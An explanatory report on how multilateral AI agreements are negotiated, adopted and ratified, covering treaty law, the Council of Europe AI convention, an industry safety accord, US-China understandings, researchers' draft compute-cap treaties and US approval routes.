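# How multilateral AI agreements are ratified: fixed texts, vetoes and partial rejection

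## How does a negotiated text become a binding agreement?

An international agreement starts as a text that governments negotiate. It binds only the governments that later accept it, and each government decides separately. Acceptance can come years after the negotiation, and a government that helped write the text may never accept it. Treaties on trade, arms and the environment work this way, and a treaty limiting artificial intelligence would too.

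Most of the rules for this process are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make treaties, in force since 1980. According to the United Nations' glossary, the *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), the rules grew out of long practice and states already treated them as binding custom, so they matter even for governments that never joined the Convention. Many of the rules are defaults, which negotiators can replace with different terms in their own treaty.

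### Treaties, political commitments and company pledges

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It can be titled a "convention", a "protocol" or an "agreement". A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and under Article 27 it cannot use its domestic law to justify the breach.

Governments can also make written commitments that they don't intend to be legally binding, which diplomats call political commitments. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, has been working on how to distinguish them from treaties. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reproduces the definition that the Commission provisionally adopted in 2026: a written agreement between states or international organisations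 which, "as such", creates no rights or obligations under international law. The participants' joint intention determines whether an agreement is binding. Fife (2026), reporting for the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained that a clause declaring an agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other clauses may contradict it. The agreement's label is weaker evidence, and a "memorandum of understanding" can turn out to be a treaty. Political commitments are quicker to put in place because nobody has to ratify them, but a government can drop one without breaching a treaty.

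A company pledge involves no state's consent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all published risk policies that refer to tests for dangerous capabilities, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Each firm wrote its own policy and can rewrite it. Fife's committee deliberately excluded private entities from its definition of non-binding agreements. National law might punish a firm for breaking a public promise, but the law of treaties does not apply. Treaties normally do not bind companies directly either, so if governments agree to limit what AI developers do, each government has to impose the limit on its own developers through domestic law.

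### An imagined compute cap, from first draft to legal force

Suppose that China and the 32 members of NATO negotiate a treaty that caps training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train one AI model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the same signatories and assumes that some states with smaller but real AI capability do not join.

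Everything is open during negotiation, including the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Negotiators also have to decide how much detail to put in the text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty with specific numbers, which it describes as guesses. It adds that a real treaty might leave such details out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any of the 33 governments can propose wording at this stage, and any that dislikes the draft can walk out. The rest can continue without it, but they may see little point if it is an essential party, meaning one whose absence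 would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The United States and China are both essential parties to a compute cap, because without either of them it would miss much of the activity it was meant to limit.

Negotiation ends with adoption, when the negotiators settle the final wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, all the states that drew up the text must ordinarily consent, so each has a veto, the power to stop the agreement by refusing. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. If all 33 states vote on the cap, 22 can adopt it, even if the United States and China both vote against it.

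Even a government that loses that vote is free to ignore the cap, because adoption does not make it binding. Under Article 24(4), adoption immediately brings into effect only the clauses on how states join, what exceptions they may claim and when the treaty starts, because states need them before the rest is in force.

The text also becomes definitive at about this point, when states authenticate it under Article 10, usually by signing or initialling it. After that, as the United Nations guide explains, no state can change a provision on its own, so a single government or parliament cannot rewrite the text for everyone. States can still correct mistakes together, and they can change the substance if they are all willing. In April 2025 the Council of Europe's member governments corrected the French version of the Council's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), almost eight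 months after the date on the treaty.

States then sign the treaty. For some treaties, signature is itself consent to be bound (Article 12), which suits routine business between two countries. A treaty capping compute would almost certainly require ratification before it bound a state. Signing it would entitle the state to ratify and, under Article 18, oblige it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

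Article 18 does not list forbidden acts, so its reach here is uncertain. A signatory would have trouble defending itself if it let a developer rush through an enormous training run before the cap took effect. It would have an easier case if its companies only built data centres for later use. They may well have time to do so, since Finke cites a frontier data centre that was built in about four months. A government that refuses to sign avoids the Article 18 duty, and may still be able to join later by accession under Article 15 if the treaty offers it.

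Each government now takes the text home for domestic approval, the vote or decision that allows it to ratify. The Vienna Convention lets each state choose the form of approval and sets no deadline. A legislature normally receives a fixed text, which it may accept or reject but not amend. If its own rules do allow amendments, they serve only as instructions to its government, which must then go back to the other 32 states or try to claim an exception for itself. If a legislature rejects the treaty, its state stays out, but nothing changes for the others unless that state's ratification is required for the treaty to enter into force. Legislatures can also use this period to pass any laws the treaty will require, in this case a law empowering a regulator to stop a company from exceeding the cap.

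Ratification is a state's formal declaration to the other parties that it is bound. For a treaty among many states, it usually takes effect when the government deposits a signed document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records (Article 16 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Some states call this same international act "acceptance" or "approval", with the same legal effect, and neither word then refers to a domestic vote. A government may still withhold the document after its parliament has voted in favour, and nothing in Articles 11 to 16 compels the government to deposit it.

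Even after several ratifications, the cap may not yet bind anyone. A treaty enters into force, and so starts to bind the states that have ratified it, when its own terms provide (Article 24). If it has no such terms, it enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented, so any of the 33 can veto it by doing nothing. Negotiators of large treaties therefore commonly set a required number of ratifications, and sometimes require certain states to be among them. Suppose the cap starts after 20 ratifications, including those of the United States and China. It could then start without Portugal, but not without China, even if the other 32 states all ratified. Until the cap enters into force, states that have ratified it remain under the Article 18 duty, but only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

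Article 25 lets states shorten the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally. Under the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), this creates a legal obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and a state can normally end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 allows this for only two named articles, and a state may declare when it signs or ratifies that it will apply them straight away. The negotiators of a compute cap could likewise provide for early reporting of large training runs and leave inspections for later. Because such duties can take effect before a parliament votes, some governments will accept them only as far as their own law allows. A 2009 agreement on the rapid-response forces of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance of former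 Soviet states, includes this limit.

### Three questions about changing the terms

A politician who complains that a treaty is "take it or leave it" could be objecting to any of three things that the law treats separately.

One question is whether anybody may amend the text before approving it. A change at that stage alters the terms for every state, so the negotiating states must agree on it together. Governments that have already won a vote at home may have to hold another.

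Opting out of some terms, by contrast, leaves the text unchanged. A state usually does this through a reservation, a statement made on joining a treaty that excludes or changes the effect of some terms for that state. For example, a government might ratify the compute cap but exclude its military laboratories. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows negotiators to prohibit reservations altogether. They can also include an option clause, which lets each party choose between listed ways of meeting an obligation, such as hosting resident inspectors or attaching monitoring devices to the chips.

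The default rule for amending a treaty already in force is awkward for a compute cap. Under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. If all 33 states had ratified and 25 of them then lowered the cap tenfold, the lower cap would apply among the 25, but the original would still govern their dealings with the other eight. Negotiators who expect to revise a number frequently will want to replace this rule with their own amendment procedure.

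A treaty can combine rules on parliamentary amendment, reservations and later revision in any way. A treaty capping compute could go to parliaments as a fixed text, forbid all reservations and still provide for regular revision of the cap. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed one draft treaty under which the parties would meet at least once a year to revise it. Specialists, too, sometimes confuse these rules. Finke classes conditions for loosening a cap, once it is in force, as a kind of reservation provision. Under the Vienna Convention, however, a reservation is a statement that a single state makes when it signs or joins a treaty, so these conditions do not qualify.

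### Why frontier AI makes approval hard

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, complicates this procedure in several ways. Few developers can build such models. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest state, so either government could defeat the purpose of a compute cap by staying out. Even fewer companies control the chip supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This concentration helps enforcement, as the paper argues, but it makes approval harder, because TSMC is Taiwanese and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. A treaty among NATO members and China would include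 neither Taiwan nor South Korea, and China would hardly accept Taiwan's signature as that of a state. Approval may also be too slow. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who want thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. A legislature can easily take longer than that over a single vote, and may end up approving a threshold that no longer limits what the negotiators intended. Finally, harm may reach states that never had a vote. Finke takes the gravest risks to fall on all of humanity, which makes nearly everyone a stakeholder, meaning anyone materially affected by an agreement, whether or not they can sign it. Yet under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. A state outside the agreement could go on training models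 above the cap, and a state with no AI industry could be harmed because others had set the cap too high.

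## Which AI agreements have been signed or drafted, and how far has approval got?

By December 2026 governments had completed one multilateral treaty devoted to AI, but it did not yet bind anyone. Six American companies had signed a safety pledge with President Trump. The United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI, and later an understanding about its military use that appears in no written statement. Researchers had also published draft treaties, but governments had not negotiated any of them. Of these, only the completed treaty has a ratification record.

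### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't limit training compute or model capabilities. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states worked on the text for two years. The members' foreign ministers adopted it in May 2024, and the Council opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

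Eleven more signed over the next two years, mostly one at a time. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database, a public register, listed 21 signatories under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the latest of them Albania in June. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) gives the same total. The register shows one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced it on 15 May, during a ministers' meeting in Chișinău, 20 months after the EU signed.

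Under Article 30, the Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), a law-journal note, lists the 11 non-member states that helped draft it.

| Group | Took part in drafting | Signed | Ratified | Does a ratification count towards the three? |
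|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| Council of Europe members inside the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The EU itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Other states | 11 | 5 | 0 | No |

The EU's ratification counts as one of the five the convention needs, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU itself is not a member. All 27 EU countries are members, and any three of them could have met that requirement by ratifying individually. Instead, the EU signed and ratified as a single body, and none of the 27 has signed separately. That single ratification covers most of the people who live in Council of Europe countries, but it still leaves the member-state requirement unmet. Even if the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel also ratified, bringing the total to five, the convention would not enter into force.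 The three missing ratifications will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including the United Kingdom and San Marino.

According to LexBlog, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, three of them Council of Europe members, the convention would bind its parties from 1 April 2027.

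The delay also keeps other countries out. States that helped write the convention could sign it straight away, although Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. States that took no part, such as China, can join only after the convention is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite them. China, which has the second most advanced AI industry, therefore cannot yet join a treaty whose supporters describe it as global.

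### Why has only the EU ratified?

In September 2024, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicted that the agreement would enter into force in 2025.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who has studied the delay, calls the convention "expressive hard law". As the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio summarises the idea, the convention is hard law in form, because it is a treaty rather than a recommendation or a code of ethics, but for now it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty. It need not change its laws until it ratifies, and the convention's institutions do not start work until enough others have ratified too. Because signing improves a government's reputation and most of the burdens come later, it may be content to sign without ratifying.

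Portfolio also gives more ordinary causes. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries, a check of existing law and sometimes new legislation. After North Macedonia signed in May 2026, for example, its government planned to carry out an analysis before ratification and to bring national law into line, with experts and civil society groups taking part, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The EU had less of this work to do because its AI Act, a detailed regulation, already covered many of the same issues.

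If that explains why the EU went first, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are good candidates to go next. All three have signed, belong to the Council of Europe, and are due to adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area, which extends EU market rules to them. Their ratifications would fill the quota of three, and the convention would then need only one more, from anybody.

The remaining explanation is political. Entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments. According to the Council of Europe's brochure on the convention, this body would determine how far parties are carrying out their obligations. It is not a court and cannot impose penalties. Portfolio suggests that governments may still fear it, because its interpretations could over time narrow their freedom to regulate while their competitors accept no similar duties.

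This last argument fits the United States, which signed under President Biden and now opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. It fits Andorra and San Marino poorly, since both signed on the first day, have no frontier developers to protect, and still have not ratified. A worried government also has a reason to ratify early, because the Conference will develop its interpretations even if some states stay outside, and only parties will have a say.

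Jimoh's idea is plausible, but the register cannot confirm it. It shows a signature without a ratification both for a government that signed for prestige and for one that is stuck in paperwork. What governments do at home is better evidence. North Macedonia's plans suggest that it intends to ratify. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, which the convention does not strictly require. A government that wanted only a symbolic gesture had no need to do so.

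The AI convention has been slow to gain ratifications, but not strikingly so for a treaty. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, including three from Council members, opened in November 2001 and got its fifth in March 2004, 28 months later. To match that, the AI convention would need four more by early January 2027. Dozens of governments signed a newer United Nations cybercrime convention in late 2025, but it has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs, according to *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free-speech group FIRE. The AI convention's record is still disappointing, because it needed only five ratifications from a group of signatories that had all said they supported it.

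Signing has some legal effect in the meantime, because the Article 18 duty under the Vienna Convention already applies. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a South Korean report from September 2026, therefore goes too far in treating the American signature as a mere expression of agreement with no legal force. But it is hard to think of anything a government would plausibly do that would breach this duty, because the AI convention's obligations are general and its exemptions are wide. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only where testing might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects these exemptions, together with the lenient treatment of private companies, to limit how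 much the convention achieves.

The convention's record is a poor basis for predicting whether governments would ratify a treaty that caps training compute. Governments can easily neglect a mild treaty because nothing obvious goes wrong while they delay, so hesitation over this one doesn't mean they would never ratify a strict one. Ministers would give a compute cap far more attention, and it would face far more opposition. The record supports a narrower lesson: a large number of first-day signatures is very little help in predicting when a treaty will take effect.

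### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American companies' pledge went from idea to signature in less than ten days. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia about principles acceptable to the industry, and sent a draft to other executives. They met President Trump for lunch on 29 September 2026, and he published the signed accord that evening. The accord's name follows an order Trump issued that day replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

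Besides Trump, the signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang and Zuckerberg. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several guests who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. Neither that article nor *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives their reasons.

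At least one of the companies could change the wording. Stan cites a Politico report in which two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text before the lunch. The other executives had seen the draft and could presumably have objected to it. Neither Stan nor Gold describes any amendment at the lunch, where the guests' choice seems to have been whether to sign. This looks much like a fixed text, although no rule prevented changes, and a company that disliked the wording could leave without affecting anyone else's commitment.

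*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a one-page text with the signatures on a second page, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it most fully. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This monitoring is to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the risk of models breaking into computer systems when nobody intended it. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. The signers leave open the possibility that governments will later write these steps into law.

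As a company pledge, the accord has no force under the law of treaties. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord has no penalties or timetable. It also has no common auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promises while examining quite different things.

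Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept. Outside audits and board committees are real commitments for a company that lacked them, and a later law could build on them. But AP notes that some of the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the agency that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The six rivals could agree within days because each kept control over how to carry out the promises and none had to take them to a legislature. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies present, did not sign. Both run cloud data centres that frontier developers use for training, so a binding limit on training would have to cover them with or without their consent.

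### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are essential parties to any limit on frontier AI, but their agreements with each other are the least substantial of all. After the September summit in Washington, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Governments can set up arrangements like these by executive decision, and they contain nothing for a legislature to ratify.

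Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find that agreement in any of the written statements that followed the talks.

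Without a text, nobody outside the room can establish what the two leaders agreed. The three descriptions overlap but differ. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system which then selects its own targets for a week. Negotiators would normally fight over that word and record the outcome in the text. Here each government can keep its own reading and sincerely accuse the other of breaking the deal.

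Because the understanding has no agreed text, parliaments cannot vote on it and other countries with advanced militaries cannot join it. A defence ministry that wants to turn it into orders for its own forces has to guess at the wording. When either leader leaves office, his successor will have only press reports of what was agreed.

A spoken commitment can in principle bind a state. The Vienna Convention applies only to written treaties, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of other agreements. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But that assurance answered a specific Danish request, and the minister had written down what he said. The accounts of Shenzhen describe no comparable exchange and give no sign that the two presidents meant to create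 a legal obligation.

Earlier governments put more in writing, even when they did not want a formal treaty. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that statement in its written summary of the meeting, so officials can still quote it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their 1963 hotline through a signed memorandum, with an annex that specified the circuits and the equipment at each end. A similar document for the AI incident channel could state which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

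An unwritten understanding has advantages. It takes no time to draft, the US Senate cannot reject it, and it may allow leaders to test an idea that neither could yet defend in public. It may lead to a text later. Until then, it is better to count it as a subject the two governments are willing to discuss than as an agreement they have approved.

### The draft treaties

Proposals from researchers are the only guide to what a binding limit on frontier AI might contain. No government has signed or ratified them, and the researchers could write them without having to satisfy another government. They are useful for working out what legislatures would be voting on.

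An early proposal is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Miotti put forward while working at the AI company Conjecture. Its main provision would ban developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. Governments would also prepare and test plans for AI emergencies, open new channels of communication, protect whistleblowers and promise not to race one another. The treaty would commit the parties to negotiate an enforcement agency later instead of creating one itself. This would make the first treaty easier to approve, but governments would probably have to return to their legislatures for a second vote on the agency, the part with the most power over them.

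The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025 at the end of their review of earlier ideas, is less absolute. A developer could train a model above the compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits. It could order a pause only if it found the risks unacceptable, which is why the treaty is called conditional. A parliament may find this easier to accept than an immediate ban, but it would be approving a power whose use it could not predict and giving foreign officials some influence over when its own companies must stop.

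*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter and much more detailed. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems until development can continue safely. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the proposed limit. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would track AI chips, gather all but the smallest clusters into facilities that inspectors can monitor, and verify what the chips are doing. People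 could keep using existing AI systems.

MIRI's draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban would help keep better algorithms from weakening the cap, but it would also make domestic approval harder, because legislators would be voting to outlaw some scientific research as well as some very large computations. MIRI's researchers conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

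Finland and Norway have since led a more limited initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to a Politico report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU supports it, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The 22 governments would still have to negotiate what the body may inspect, and the two countries with the most AI activity to inspect would have to grant it access.

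## Who approves an agreement inside the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom?

An American president who signed one of these draft treaties would need Congress's help before the United States could carry it out. Xi Jinping would need a vote, which he could expect to win, and a British prime minister could ratify without a vote on the treaty. Negotiators know these approval rules while they bargain, so the rules affect what goes into a text as well as what happens to it afterwards.

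### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other over a text, and each also bargains at home with the people whose approval it needs, such as legislators, ministries and powerful industries. A government's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that these people would accept. Two governments can both ratify a deal only if it lies in both win-sets.

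Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how much to cut the largest training run a developer may carry out. One of the 100 senators would accept a cut of at most 1%, another at most 2%, and so on up to a senator who would accept 100%. A cut of 50% would then get 51 votes, and a cut of 34% would get 67. Suppose also that China's leaders refuse any cut below some minimum, because they think a small cut is not worth the inspections that come with it.

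| Senate votes needed | Deepest cut that passes | Possible deals if China insists on at least 30% | Possible deals if China insists on at least 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 30–50% | 40–50% |
| 60 | 41% | 30–41% | 40–41% |
| 67 | 34% | 30–34% | None |

The senators hold the same opinions in every row. A higher threshold shrinks the American win-set because it gives the deciding vote to a more reluctant senator. If China insists on 40%, a two-thirds rule prevents any deal, even though most senators would vote for one.

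Real approvers care about more than the size of a cut. A senator who thinks a cut is too deep might accept it in return for better inspections or money spent on something else. Putnam called such compensation a side payment, and governments use it to widen their win-sets.

He also distinguished between a government that chooses to break an agreement and one that wants the agreement but loses the vote at home, and he called the second case involuntary defection. China would have to worry about both if it signed a compute cap with an American president.

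### Does a reluctant legislature help a negotiator?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator who plainly cannot make a concession may get the other side to make it instead. Political scientists call this idea Schelling's conjecture when they apply it to domestic approval. In the example, if China's minimum is 30% and the Senate needs only 51 votes, the two governments might split the difference at 40%. If the Senate needs 67, China can get at most 34%. The 67-vote rule would therefore help an American negotiator who wanted a shallow cut, even though it limits what he can agree to.

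The same rule prevents a deal if China's minimum turns out to be 40%. A constraint helps a negotiator only while the win-sets overlap, and a negotiator who isn't sure of the other side's minimum can't tell how much constraint is safe. The other side also has to believe the constraint is real. China would have little reason to give way if it thought the President could persuade the doubtful senators.

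The evidence is mixed on whether constraints at home help a government negotiate. Simon Hug and Thomas König's *In View of Ratification* (2002) covers the negotiations for the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, which every member state had to ratify. They found that governments facing harder ratification at home were better at getting unwelcome issues removed from the agenda. Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam collected case studies of international bargaining in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993). Evans concluded from them that leaders rarely tried to limit their own freedom to negotiate and rarely gained when they did.

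These findings are compatible. The governments at Amsterdam had real constraints and did not need to invent any, and their gains were mostly the removal of provisions they disliked. If AI negotiations go the same way, a government with a difficult legislature will find it much easier to keep military laboratories or intrusive inspections out of a treaty than to add anything. If several such governments each remove what they dislike, the treaty could easily end up with no substantive obligations.

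### The United States: four routes

Every way of approving an agreement in the United States starts with the President. Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements* that the Supreme Court treats the power to negotiate treaties as the President's alone. Congress cannot make him open talks. After the September summit with Xi, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. While he holds that view, the United States has no way to approve a compute cap.

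A president who wanted an AI agreement would have a real choice about how to get it approved, because no court has drawn a clear line between agreements that must go to the Senate and those that need not. According to a draft restatement of American foreign relations law, published in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, the question is unclear and contested, and presidents and Congress have mostly settled it between themselves. American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements that go to the Senate, a narrower meaning than in international law.

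The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. The President then decides whether to ratify it. Senators can attach conditions to their consent, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Mulligan explains that, under established practice, the President can't ratify a treaty without accepting those conditions.

President Obama took this route with New START, the nuclear arms treaty he and President Medvedev signed in April 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. In March, before the text was final, two Republican leaders in the Senate had warned Obama that senators were unlikely to approve a treaty that limited missile defences. The finished treaty hardly restricted them, although its preamble acknowledged a link between offensive and defensive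 weapons. Schelling would have predicted this result, but Obama didn't want such limits either, so the warning may have made no difference.

The administration also promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The money was meant to win over doubtful Republicans and required no change to the treaty. Senator John McCain then proposed deleting the preamble's sentence on missile defence, which would have sent the text back to Moscow, but the Senate rejected his amendment by 59 votes to 37.

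On 22 December 2010, eight months after the signing, the Senate consented to the treaty by 71 to 26. With 97 senators voting, a two-thirds majority required 65 votes. Democrats and their independent allies supplied 58, so the treaty needed seven Republican votes and got 13. Under a simple majority rule, the Democrats could have passed it alone. If the vote had been delayed until January, when newly elected senators took their seats, and every senator had voted, the treaty would have needed 14 Republican votes.

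New START limited government-owned weapons, and a president can order the armed forces to retire missiles. A compute cap would limit private companies, which makes the Senate's consent less useful. Mulligan distinguishes self-executing treaty terms, which American courts can apply directly, from terms that bind the country internationally but that courts can't enforce until Congress passes a law. Even if negotiators tried to write a self-executing cap, it would need penalties, a regulator and a budget, and American lawyers generally accept that a treaty can't create a crime by itself. A president who chose the Senate route would probably have to win 67 votes for the treaty and then get a separate law through both houses.

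Senate approval also gives a treaty only limited protection against withdrawal. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the United Nations climate convention, which had the Senate's consent. The Justice Department argued in 2020 that the President alone has the power to withdraw from treaties. Congress disagrees, at least about NATO. A law passed for 2024 forbids the President to leave the alliance without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* explains. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it. Without one, the main protection would be the notice period. Finke recommends four months for a compute cap, so a new president who gave notice on taking office in January could have the country out by late May.

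Congress can instead authorise or approve an agreement through **an ordinary law passed by both houses**. This requires a simple majority in each house, but most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress has waived that requirement in advance for some trade agreements under its fast-track rules. This route is easier than finding 67 votes in the Senate, but the House of Representatives must also approve, and it may be more hostile than the Senate.

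Congress used this route for arms control in 1972, when it approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers by joint resolution. The U.S. Code now bars any action under an act of Congress that would oblige the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through the treaty power or further legislation. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model is an armament. But if a cap covered military laboratories, senators would have a strong argument under this provision that the President needed their votes, whether for a treaty or a new law.

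A single Act of Congress seems the best way to approve limits on private training. It could authorise the President to join the agreement, forbid American developers to exceed the cap, and fund the inspectors. The research ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also need legislation. Any such law would have to comply with the Constitution, which outranks both treaties and statutes, and a ban on publishing certain research would certainly be challenged on constitutional grounds.

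A law would also be more durable at home. A later president might withdraw from the agreement but could not repeal the statute, so American companies would remain under the cap until Congress changed the law. Opponents would therefore probably demand a clause ending the domestic cap if the agreement ended. This route could also make revisions easier. The Justice Department has concluded that Congress can authorise the President to modify the country's obligations under an earlier treaty, including an arms control treaty. If the other parties agreed to a lower cap, the President might not need the votes of 67 senators again.

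The United States makes most of its binding agreements as **executive agreements**, without the Senate's consent. The ALI Adviser cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Most executive agreements rest at least partly on a statute. A few rest only on the President's own constitutional powers. He can make only these without any vote, and he can usually end them the same way. The legal publication Lawfare classes the Paris climate agreement as one of these. Obama joined it, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

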